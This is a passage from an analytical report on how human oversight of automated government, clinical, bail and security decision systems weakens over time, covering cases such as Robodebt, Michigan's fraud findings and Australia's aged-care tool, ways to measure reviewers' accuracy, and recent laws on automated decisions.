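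The penalty for fraud was four times the overpayment, so someone who had received US$1,000 too much could owe US$5,000, plus interest. After claimants brought a federal lawsuit, the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015. It then reviewed the findings made since the launch.

| | Fraud findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
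| Fully automated | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Staff involvement may have prevented some errors, but the two groups could also have contained different kinds of cases. Either way, the 44% figure shows that involving a person somewhere in the process was not enough to make its findings reliable. A reversal means that the finding of fraud did not stand, but the person might still have been overpaid through an honest mistake. In 2022 the state agreed to pay US$20 million to settle a class action.

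### Australia's aged-care tool

Older Australians who want government-funded help at home first see an assessor, who fills in a questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. A rules-based algorithm then sets their level of funding, and another sets their priority for receiving it.

Assessors could override both results until 1 November 2025, when the power ended under a new Aged Care Act, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The article also reports that a Senate hearing was told the decision to end it was made before the 2024–25 budget. Emails in the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) show officials agreeing on bullet points about the override on 14 October, less than three weeks before it ended.

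The trade publication HelloCare (2026) reports that assessors had heard they would be able to apply clinical judgement to the tool's results, but that the government removed this ability without a public announcement. A consultant who helped design the tool called the final system a betrayal of what the working group intended.

*Aged care single assessment system*, a report by the national audit office (ANAO), says that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days. The override was still available then, so its removal cannot have caused that backlog. But the new rules could affect who waited longest afterwards, because assessors could no longer correct a priority category.

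Complaints grew during the first half of 2026. Twenty-one federal politicians signed an open letter calling for human oversight. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation, which the Australian Human Rights Commission supported in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). In June the government began a rapid review without announcing it, according to SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026), which also reported that a man died after the system gave him low priority. A concession in July did not satisfy critics, according to SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026).

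Aged Care Guide reports that when people asked for a review of their assessment, reviewers changed or set aside 132 of the 224 decisions they ruled on (59%) and affirmed the other 92. Another 215 requests were withdrawn, and 102 had no legal standing. The 59% is not the tool's error rate, because people with a strong case were probably more likely to ask for a review and see it through.

According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal power to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate, and the public could not tell how answers led to results. The department had also failed to follow two of the Royal Commission's recommendations on automated decisions. One was to explain the decisions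 and allow people to challenge them, and the other concerned independent auditing. The investigation did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct or how often people received a wrong one.

The department cited 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the funding algorithm. Aged Care Guide reports that officials admitted in parliament that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch. Both accounts could be true, because the department could have tested the questions without testing the finished rules that turn answers into funding. The Ombudsman noted that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

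The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let officials replace the algorithm's result with their own decision when that result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower way of escalating complex cases. In November a Senate committee also called for legislation to restore the override (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*). The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 and to publish an independent review of the algorithms later that year.

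### The cases side by side

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Michigan | Aged care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier human role | Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year | Staff decided cases, and continued to do so | Staff decided whether there was fraud | Assessors could override the result |
| What the system took over | Calculating debts from average income | Choosing which applications to check | Finding fraud | Setting funding and priority |
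| Default | Demand for repayment | Staff could cut the benefit if the applicant did not answer | Finding of fraud | The tool's result |
| Warning | Legal advice in 2014 | Internal legal advice and ombudsman's criticism in 2017 | Federal lawsuit in 2015 | Objections from a member of the design group |
| Scale | More than 400,000 people and A$1.73 billion | Almost 93,000 applications selected | 62,784 fraud findings reviewed | National system, with 113,150 people awaiting assessment in October 2025 |
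| Evidence of error | Frequent errors, but no single rate | Benefits cut in 60–70% of selected cases, with no check of correctness | 85% of automated findings reversed | Error rate never tested |

In Robodebt and Michigan, the system treated a missing answer as evidence against the person, and in the Dutch case, staff could do the same. This affects later attempts to measure accuracy from an agency's own files, because an uncontested debt looks the same there as a genuine one.

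Assessors cannot override the aged-care tool, so the override rate is zero whether they disagree with one result in a hundred or with half of them. If their views of the tool change, that will have to show up elsewhere, perhaps in how they answer the questions. Wisconsin caseworkers altered children's scores when a questionnaire determined payments, but there is no comparable evidence about Australian assessors.

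### Drift or a decision at the start

If drift explains these cases, the systems became harmful gradually, through small changes in practice. The main rival explanation is that governments built in the harm from the start, in some cases unlawfully, and that later practice only hid it. If so, the files should contain an early decision that made the harm likely, and the harm should have begun as soon as that decision took effect.

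Robodebt closely fits the rival explanation. Income averaging was part of the original proposal, officials had legal advice about it before the cabinet committee met, and the Royal Commission found the scheme flawed from the outset. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the government's data for the Commission, said the conflict with long-standing policy "should have been obvious from the start", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. There were many more wrong debts once the scheme grew from a pilot to 20,000 notices a week, but the method was already wrong in the pilot.

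The scheme may have lasted more than four years partly because officials gradually came to accept poor practice as normal, a pattern that resembles Vaughan's normalisation of deviance. The Royal Commission recommended that the departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not, which suggests that leaving unwelcome advice in draft had become a habit. The 2017 reviews concentrated on making the system easier to use, and this may have made its basic method seem settled.

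But the National Anti-Corruption Commission also found intentional deception by officials in both 2015 and 2017. Vaughan's structural secrecy at NASA, by contrast, did not require anyone to conceal anything. The scheme might have ended in its second year if the Ombudsman had known the full history of the legal advice, so habit alone is a poor explanation for its survival.

The Dutch case is harder to classify. The 2024 inquiry blames wrong choices in the design and operation of the law, some of them almost 20 years old, and the all-or-nothing approach could ruin a family whatever the risk model did. The study of how staff handled selected cases supports this view, because people picked by other checks fared no better. But the inquiry also describes how fraud policy hardened over 30 years. Politicians cut budgets and left agencies to decide how to save the money. Agencies came to justify anti-fraud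 work by the sums it would recover, which encouraged them to look for fraud even where there was none. Officials eventually stopped distinguishing between fraud and honest mistakes.

The model was meant to find applications likely to contain errors, but the inquiry found that officials confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud. An analysis in 2022 found that they had also used the risk scores for more than selecting applications. A later review by the consultancy PwC found that sharing scores with other bodies had not directly caused anyone to lose benefits, so the sharing may have done less damage than the rules on repayment.

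The committee insists that the affair was not a natural phenomenon, and that everything followed from people's choices, actions, omissions or looking away. Such choices can still produce drift. Dekker calls the longer maintenance intervals at Alaska Airlines drift, even though committees approved them, because each increase was small and nobody had chosen the total. In the Dutch case, parliament chose the harsh laws, but there is less evidence that anyone chose the combined effect of strict laws, smaller budgets, financial targets and deferential courts. The record therefore supports the view that the rules were designed deliberately and that the way they came to work together was partly drift.

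Michigan's software could make fraud findings automatically from its introduction until a definite date, which points to design as the cause of the wrong findings. The review's totals cover the whole period, so they do not show whether the system was equally unreliable throughout. A reversal rate that was high in the first month and stayed high would confirm the design explanation, while a rising rate would suggest that practice had also changed. The cause is less clear in cases that involved staff, who may have gradually come to trust the system too much or may have followed poor instructions from the start.

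The new law removed the aged-care override on a single day. This was a policy decision rather than drift, even though officials did not announce it widely. The system has run without an override for little more than a year, and no one has published month-by-month evidence of how assessors' work has changed. The removal could still lead to drift if assessors stop recording details they believe the algorithm will ignore.

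A different Australian welfare system fits drift theory more closely. The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises job seekers who do not meet their obligations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* reports that the responsible department developed a change to the law but did not carry it through into its own policies and processes. The system automatically cancelled 45 job seekers' payments under the provision concerned before the department paused such decisions in September 2024. In this example of Leveson's asynchronous evolution, the original design may have been lawful, but it became a problem because it stayed the same when the law changed.

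### The limits of inquiries

Official inquiries start from a known failure, so they have the same hindsight problem as accident investigations. An agency that ignored legal advice or removed a human check without causing a scandal seldom gets the same attention.

The Ombudsman's April 2017 report on Robodebt would have led readers to conclude, wrongly, that the scheme was consistent with the law. The Ombudsman's investigators depended on what the departments chose to give them. The Royal Commission later recommended that agency heads have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations, and that the Ombudsman have stronger powers to obtain information.

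The Royal Commission had far more evidence. The government produced over 958,000 documents for it, and 115 witnesses testified, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). But even large inquiries are more likely to find deliberate choices than gradual, unplanned changes in practice when both occurred. A cabinet decision produces a submission, a date and a list of attendees, but a habit of skipping a step may produce nothing in writing, especially if everyone in the office shares it.

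Investigators who have to decide who was responsible will look for acts they can attribute to particular people. The Dutch committee tried to avoid this by concentrating more on why the affair happened than on who was to blame, and it found more evidence of gradual change than the Robodebt investigations did. Some of that difference may come from the questions the investigators asked.

An inquiry's findings also depend on the standard it applies. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found that two had engaged in corrupt conduct and four had not. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated only particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018, and used the definition of corruption in its own legislation. Its finding that four people had not engaged in corrupt conduct does not mean that they acted well or that the Royal Commission misread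 the documents.

Missing records can also make some questions impossible to answer. Dienst Toeslagen refers to an earlier analysis of why nobody can now reconstruct how the model selected applicants. Its researchers could count letters and telephone calls, but they could not check whether each family had deserved to lose its benefit.

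## Ways to detect and limit drift, and the evidence for them

The Dutch benefits office could not establish which families had deserved to lose money because it started checking years after its staff had made the decisions. To notice drift, an organisation has to start measuring soon after launch, while it can still find out how well staff handled each case. Some safeguards measure drift, and others try to prevent it by changing what staff see or how much effort each response takes. Any safeguard can weaken, because the people who run it are usually as short of time as everyone else.

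### Checking each reviewer's overrides

An override rate does not show which staff override well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) presents a way to measure this among bail judges in a large US city, where an algorithm recommends release or detention.

A judge may override the algorithm to release more people in general, or because they disagree with it about who is risky. To isolate the disagreement, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or face a new arrest. If only 12 of the algorithm's 80 lowest-risk defendants would have done either, the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate. Nobody observes what detained defendants would have done, but because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random,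 the researchers could estimate it from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. The judges who beat the algorithm and those who did worse overrode it at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a manager could not have told them apart by override rate. The less accurate judges more often made harsher decisions after another defendant's violent crime, a reaction that may help explain Kentucky's return to cash bail.

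The study shows that an organisation can measure the quality of each person's overrides, even with selective labels. Nobody gave the judges their results and tracked their later decisions, so the study does not show that such measurement improves decisions. The method also needs many cases per judge and a single agreed aim. By law, these judges were supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct. Virginia's judges deliberately spared young defendants, so they might have appeared incompetent on a similar test.

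Hospitals can check overrides more cheaply by having a pharmacist review them afterwards. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings about very severe interactions between 2019 and 2021. Pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, or about 25 changes per 1,000 overrides reviewed. Most of the overrides were therefore probably sound, unless the pharmacists had also come to accept them out of habit.

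To detect drift, the hospital would have to repeat such a check at intervals, slipping in some old cases to see whether the pharmacists still judged them the same way. It would also have to include some warnings that prescribers accepted.

### Planting cases with known answers

Airports have long used software called threat image projection to test baggage screeners, who almost never see a real threat. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat and learn at once whether it was a test. Managers get a continuous measure of how many planted threats each screener finds. The tests are also meant to counter people's tendency to overlook rare things, by showing screeners threats more often.

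In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million tests that 728 screeners at one European airport took between July 2015 and June 2019. In each test, software added an image of a threat to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, which it did for 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items. Those whose hit rate on the planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, so the planted images measure a skill that matters at work.

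One screener's score is noisy, because some images are much easier than others. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not chance. If a set of images has reliability r, a set k times as large has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the first half-year, 93 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for a rough comparison. A reliability of 0.8, the minimum that Buser and colleagues recommend if a score has consequences for someone's job, required 159. By the last half-year, 93 images would have given a reliability of only about 0.53. Reaching 0.7 required 189 images, and more than half the screeners had not seen that many.

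The test became less precise because screeners were finding a growing share of the planted items, which left less room for their scores to differ. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images, but the data are not enough to tell which. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Scores could therefore rise even as screeners got worse at finding real threats, and Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

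Some planted images also look fake. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 600 planted images to 83 professional screeners in a simulated task. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to spot. Without these flaws, the airport's miss rate on planted images would have been only slightly higher, at about 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

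A hospital could use the same method by planting old X-rays that contain a confirmed cancer but that the AI rates as normal. This would show whether doctors still search X-rays the AI has not flagged. The method suits a child-protection hotline less well, because nobody knows the right answer for a family with a score of 19. A hotline could instead plant a known error, such as a score calculated from another family's records. It would have to delete the planted cases before developers retrained the model.

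### Reviewing a random sample

Planted cases measure how staff handle errors that someone anticipated. To find unexpected errors, an organisation can fully review a random sample of real cases, whatever their score. This also reduces the selective labels problem.

Suppose a system leaves 10,000 cases a month unflagged, and reviewers examine a random 200 of them (2%). If the system should have flagged 1% of the unflagged cases, reviewers will find an average of two misses a month. If the miss rate doubles, they will find an average of four. But a single month's count is weak evidence of whether the rate has changed, because chance alone produces four or more misses in about 14% of months when the rate is still 1%, and two or fewer in about 24% of months when it has doubled.

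Pooling several months makes the difference much clearer. The alarm level in the table is the number of misses that prompts an investigation, set so that the chance of a false alarm is about 5% or less.

| Months pooled | Reviews | Average misses at 1% | Average misses at 2% | Alarm level | Chance of detecting a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 37% |
| 3 | 600 | 6 | 12 | 11 | 65% |
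| 6 | 1,200 | 12 | 24 | 19 | 87% |
| 12 | 2,400 | 24 | 48 | 33 | 99% |

The doubled rate means about 100 extra misses a month, or about 600 over the six months it takes to have an 87% chance of noticing the increase. An organisation that cannot accept this could review 1,200 cases every month, which gives the same chance within one month at six times the monthly cost. It could also sample more heavily from cases just below the cut-off, where misses are probably more common, and then weight the results to allow for the uneven sampling.

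The calculation assumes that full review catches every miss. If reviewers catch only half, the expected counts in the table halve. The calculation also assumes that the organisation knows the miss rate at launch. If it reviewed only 200 cases at the start, its estimate would be too uncertain to compare with later results, so the sample should be largest in the first months.

The case for random review here rests on statistics, not on a trial of its effect on drift. The most likely weakness of random review is that it takes staff away from cases that seem more urgent. When Allegheny's hotline was overwhelmed in 2017, screeners skipped even the required score search, and a sample of apparently safe cases would be even easier to skip. Reviewers may also skim a case if they know it was not flagged. Mixing sampled cases with flagged ones and hiding the score until the reviewer decides would make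 this selective skimming harder. For a hotline, full review could mean reading all the records, because sending investigators to randomly chosen families would intrude on people nobody had reason to suspect.

### Removing low-value warnings

If staff ignore warnings because most are useless, the obvious remedy is to show fewer. *Optimizing Best Practice Advisory alerts in electronic medical records* (Ng, Kansal and colleagues) describes an attempt to do this that began in 2019 at a Singapore hospital group. A committee of doctors, pharmacists and computing staff looked for frequent warnings that staff usually dismissed. For example, nurses had been getting prompts to review patients' allergies, which they had no authority to do. The committee stopped those prompts and found that dentists, who should have been getting them, were not.

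Between 2018 and 2021, the number of warnings that interrupted staff fell by 59.6%, and the share that staff acted on rose from 8% to 54.7%. Deleting warnings that everybody ignored can explain only part of that rise. If the hospital had done nothing else, about 40 of every 100 original warnings would have remained, and staff would still have acted on eight of them, or 20%. To reach 54.7%, staff must have acted on about 22 of those 40, nearly three times as many as before.

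Other factors may have contributed to the result. The hospital moved some warnings to a better point in the workflow and added many new ones, raising the number of different warnings from 54 to 360. The new ones may have been easier to act on. The comparison had no control group, and the pandemic fell between the two years. Any response other than dismissing or merely acknowledging a warning counted as acting on it, whether or not the response helped the patient. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) found in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* that only five of 44 studies of drug-interaction warnings had assessed what happened to patients.

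Removing a warning because staff override it can also repeat ICE's mistake of judging a tool by its users' habits. The Singapore committee deleted a reminder about urinary catheters, similar to the one that Wang and colleagues studied, because staff often overrode it. The decision is more defensible because the committee also consulted infection specialists, who thought that teaching would work better. The committee included no junior doctors because of their training and short postings, although in Seoul junior doctors' override rates had risen faster than professors'.

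Warnings need repeated review because people keep asking for new ones. The Singapore hospital now requires each new warning to have a named clinician responsible for it and a plan for measuring its effect. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) reports that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee reviewed 84 warnings in two rounds and cut the number of times warnings appeared each week by more than 70,000, or 15.4%. Those figures imply that warnings still appeared more than 380,000 times a week.

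### Requiring written reasons

Making staff explain an override is supposed to slow them down and give managers something to check. The best test of written reasons comes from antibiotic prescribing, though clinicians there were departing from guidelines rather than a machine's recommendation. Researchers randomly assigned 47 primary-care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive up to three measures for 18 months. One measure was a prompt in the record system that asked for a written justification. Another showed clinicians how their prescribing compared with their colleagues'. Both reduced inappropriate prescribing. *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (Infection Control Today, 2017) reports what happened in the year after the measures stopped.

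| | Inappropriate prescribing during the trial | In the year after it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Control practices | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The justification group's prescribing was no longer distinguishable from the controls', while the peer-comparison group still prescribed fewer unnecessary antibiotics. According to Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017), the researchers suggested that peer comparison had made careful prescribing part of clinicians' "professional self-image", whereas written justification depended on the prompt. Nobody measured self-image, and all the clinicians had volunteered. But the trial is good evidence that requiring written reasons can change behaviour while the requirement lasts, and that the change can disappear within a year of its removal.

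The effect of peer comparison can fade too. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* reports that monthly feedback on antibiotic prescribing at primary-care clinics in the University of Pennsylvania's health system stopped in October 2018 because the funding ended. *Analysis of Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses*, an earlier summary of the same research, reports that antibiotic prescribing for respiratory illness was higher over the next 14 months.

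Written reasons for overrides can also become uninformative while staff are still required to give them. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined a Saudi hospital where doctors overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction warnings. In a third of the overrides, the reason given was "Will Monitor as Recommended", which does not show whether anyone monitored the patient. A hospital could check this by comparing a sample of these overrides with the patients' later blood tests.

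Where staff must give reasons only for overrides, as in Allegheny, the extra writing falls entirely on those who disagree with the system. An organisation worried about deference could also ask for reasons for a random sample of acceptances.

### Waiting, practising and renewing approvals

Three other remedies have a clear logic but much less evidence. One is ageing, which raises a case's priority as it waits. This is meant to keep waits for unflagged cases from slowly growing, but the settings can become outdated. Suppose urgent cases get a one-hour head start. When ordinary cases wait 90 minutes, an hour is a large advantage. If the backlog grows until they wait ten hours, urgent cases wait about nine, and the head start hardly helps. Managers would have to watch the longest waits in both groups and adjust the head start when the backlog changes. Staff can also defeat the rule by closing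 and reopening an old case, if that resets its clock.

Scheduled practice without the tool addresses Bainbridge's problem of fading skill and gives the organisation a regular measure of what staff can do unaided. The colonoscopy research offers only indirect evidence on whether such practice works. The Polish and Japanese doctors all did some examinations without AI, but the results conflicted, and neither study compared doctors who had scheduled practice with doctors who had none. Switching off the tool may also cause doctors to miss growths in real patients, so practising on stored recordings would be safer. Practice could become a formality if the cases are easy or busy departments keep postponing it.

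Expiry dates on approvals are meant to stop permissions from piling up. For example, a standing rule that lets a coding agent run commands without asking would end unless someone renewed it. Raised thresholds and temporary exemptions from review could expire in the same way.

However, renewals add more prompts. A developer with 20 rules that expire every 90 days would have about 80 renewals a year, and would probably start approving them as quickly as individual commands. Software could reduce the number by dropping unused rules without asking and requesting renewal only for broad or dangerous ones. A renewal screen that listed what the agent had done under the rule would give the developer a basis for deciding. No trial described here has tested whether people renew permissions more carefully than they grant them.

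### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to requiring organisations to watch for drift. It classes many systems used in public benefits, hiring and policing as high-risk. Suppliers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them, stay aware of automation bias and override their output. Suppliers must also collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's life. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, and must monitor how the systems operate.

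These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It moved the date for standalone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into other products have until 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The delay was meant partly to ensure that technical standards and guidelines were ready first. Once the duties apply, a supplier could still collect years of data on the software's accuracy without measuring how often the people overseeing it catch its errors. The Act does not expressly require that measurement.

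The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added Article 22C to the UK GDPR, the United Kingdom's main data-protection law. The article has been in force since 5 February 2026 and applies to significant decisions about a person that rely solely on automated processing, meaning there is "no meaningful human involvement". The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

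Drift could therefore change which rules apply. If officials read every file carefully in the first year but approve whatever the screen shows by the third, their involvement may no longer be meaningful, and Article 22C would then apply. Nobody would know unless someone had measured how the officials worked, which the Act does not require. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* reports that ministers can add safeguards by regulation and define meaningful involvement, and that the data-protection regulator opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 March 2026.

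Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that an older duty applies when an official does make a decision with AI's help. Under a 1976 House of Lords ruling, a public authority must take reasonable steps to inform itself before deciding, and Huq thinks this should include finding out whether an AI system is suitable and reliable. The argument is sensible, but courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made, so they may well accept infrequent checks.

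California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, limits how employers can use automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers and applies from 1 July 2027. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. An employer that relies primarily on one must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. The employer may not use a result that the reviewer cannot corroborate. The employee must receive a notice that a human reviewed the decision, and each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

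The California law applies to each decision separately. It does not require employers to count how often reviewers disagree with the system or to test whether they notice mistakes. If reviewers corroborated all 500 dismissals that a system recommended in a year, the notices would read the same whether the system was excellent or the reviewers never opened a file. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system, the law puts the burden of proof on the employer, which is a good reason to keep evidence of each review.

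None of the three laws expressly requires an organisation to measure the quality of human oversight over time. Aviation security already has such a rule. Buser and colleagues note that the European Union requires extra training for baggage screeners whose hit rate on planted images falls below a threshold.

### Whether human review is only a formality

Critics of these laws can argue that human review is often a formality, so requiring more of it protects nobody and may make a bad system look respectable. Substantial evidence supports this argument. In Anthropic's experiment most testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and Michigan reversed many fraud findings in which staff had taken some part. Review can also do harm, as in the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, where overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points compared with following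 the algorithm at the same release rate.

The quality of review varies, and organisations can test it. The same bail study found that some judges improved on the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked, such as a defendant's mental health or finances. Airport tests distinguish stronger screeners from weaker ones, and the results carry over to real smuggled items. The design of the work can also affect how carefully people check. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports that recruiters working with a lower-quality AI learned to interact with it better and improved their performance, mainly because of gains among the more experienced ones. Few organisations would buy worse software for this reason, but the result suggests that people do not inevitably defer to a machine's recommendations.

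This reply works only if organisations run the tests and act on what they find. A reviewer who keeps missing planted errors may need training, fewer cases or different work. If nobody in a department improves on the system's decisions, managers may have to stop presenting human review as a safeguard and put the money into better software or easier appeals. Organisations also have reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. Someone accused of fraud because they missed a message in an old online account needs a person who can hear the explanation and cancel the finding. An organisation can test this too, by planting an appeal with a good excuse and seeing whether anyone accepts it.
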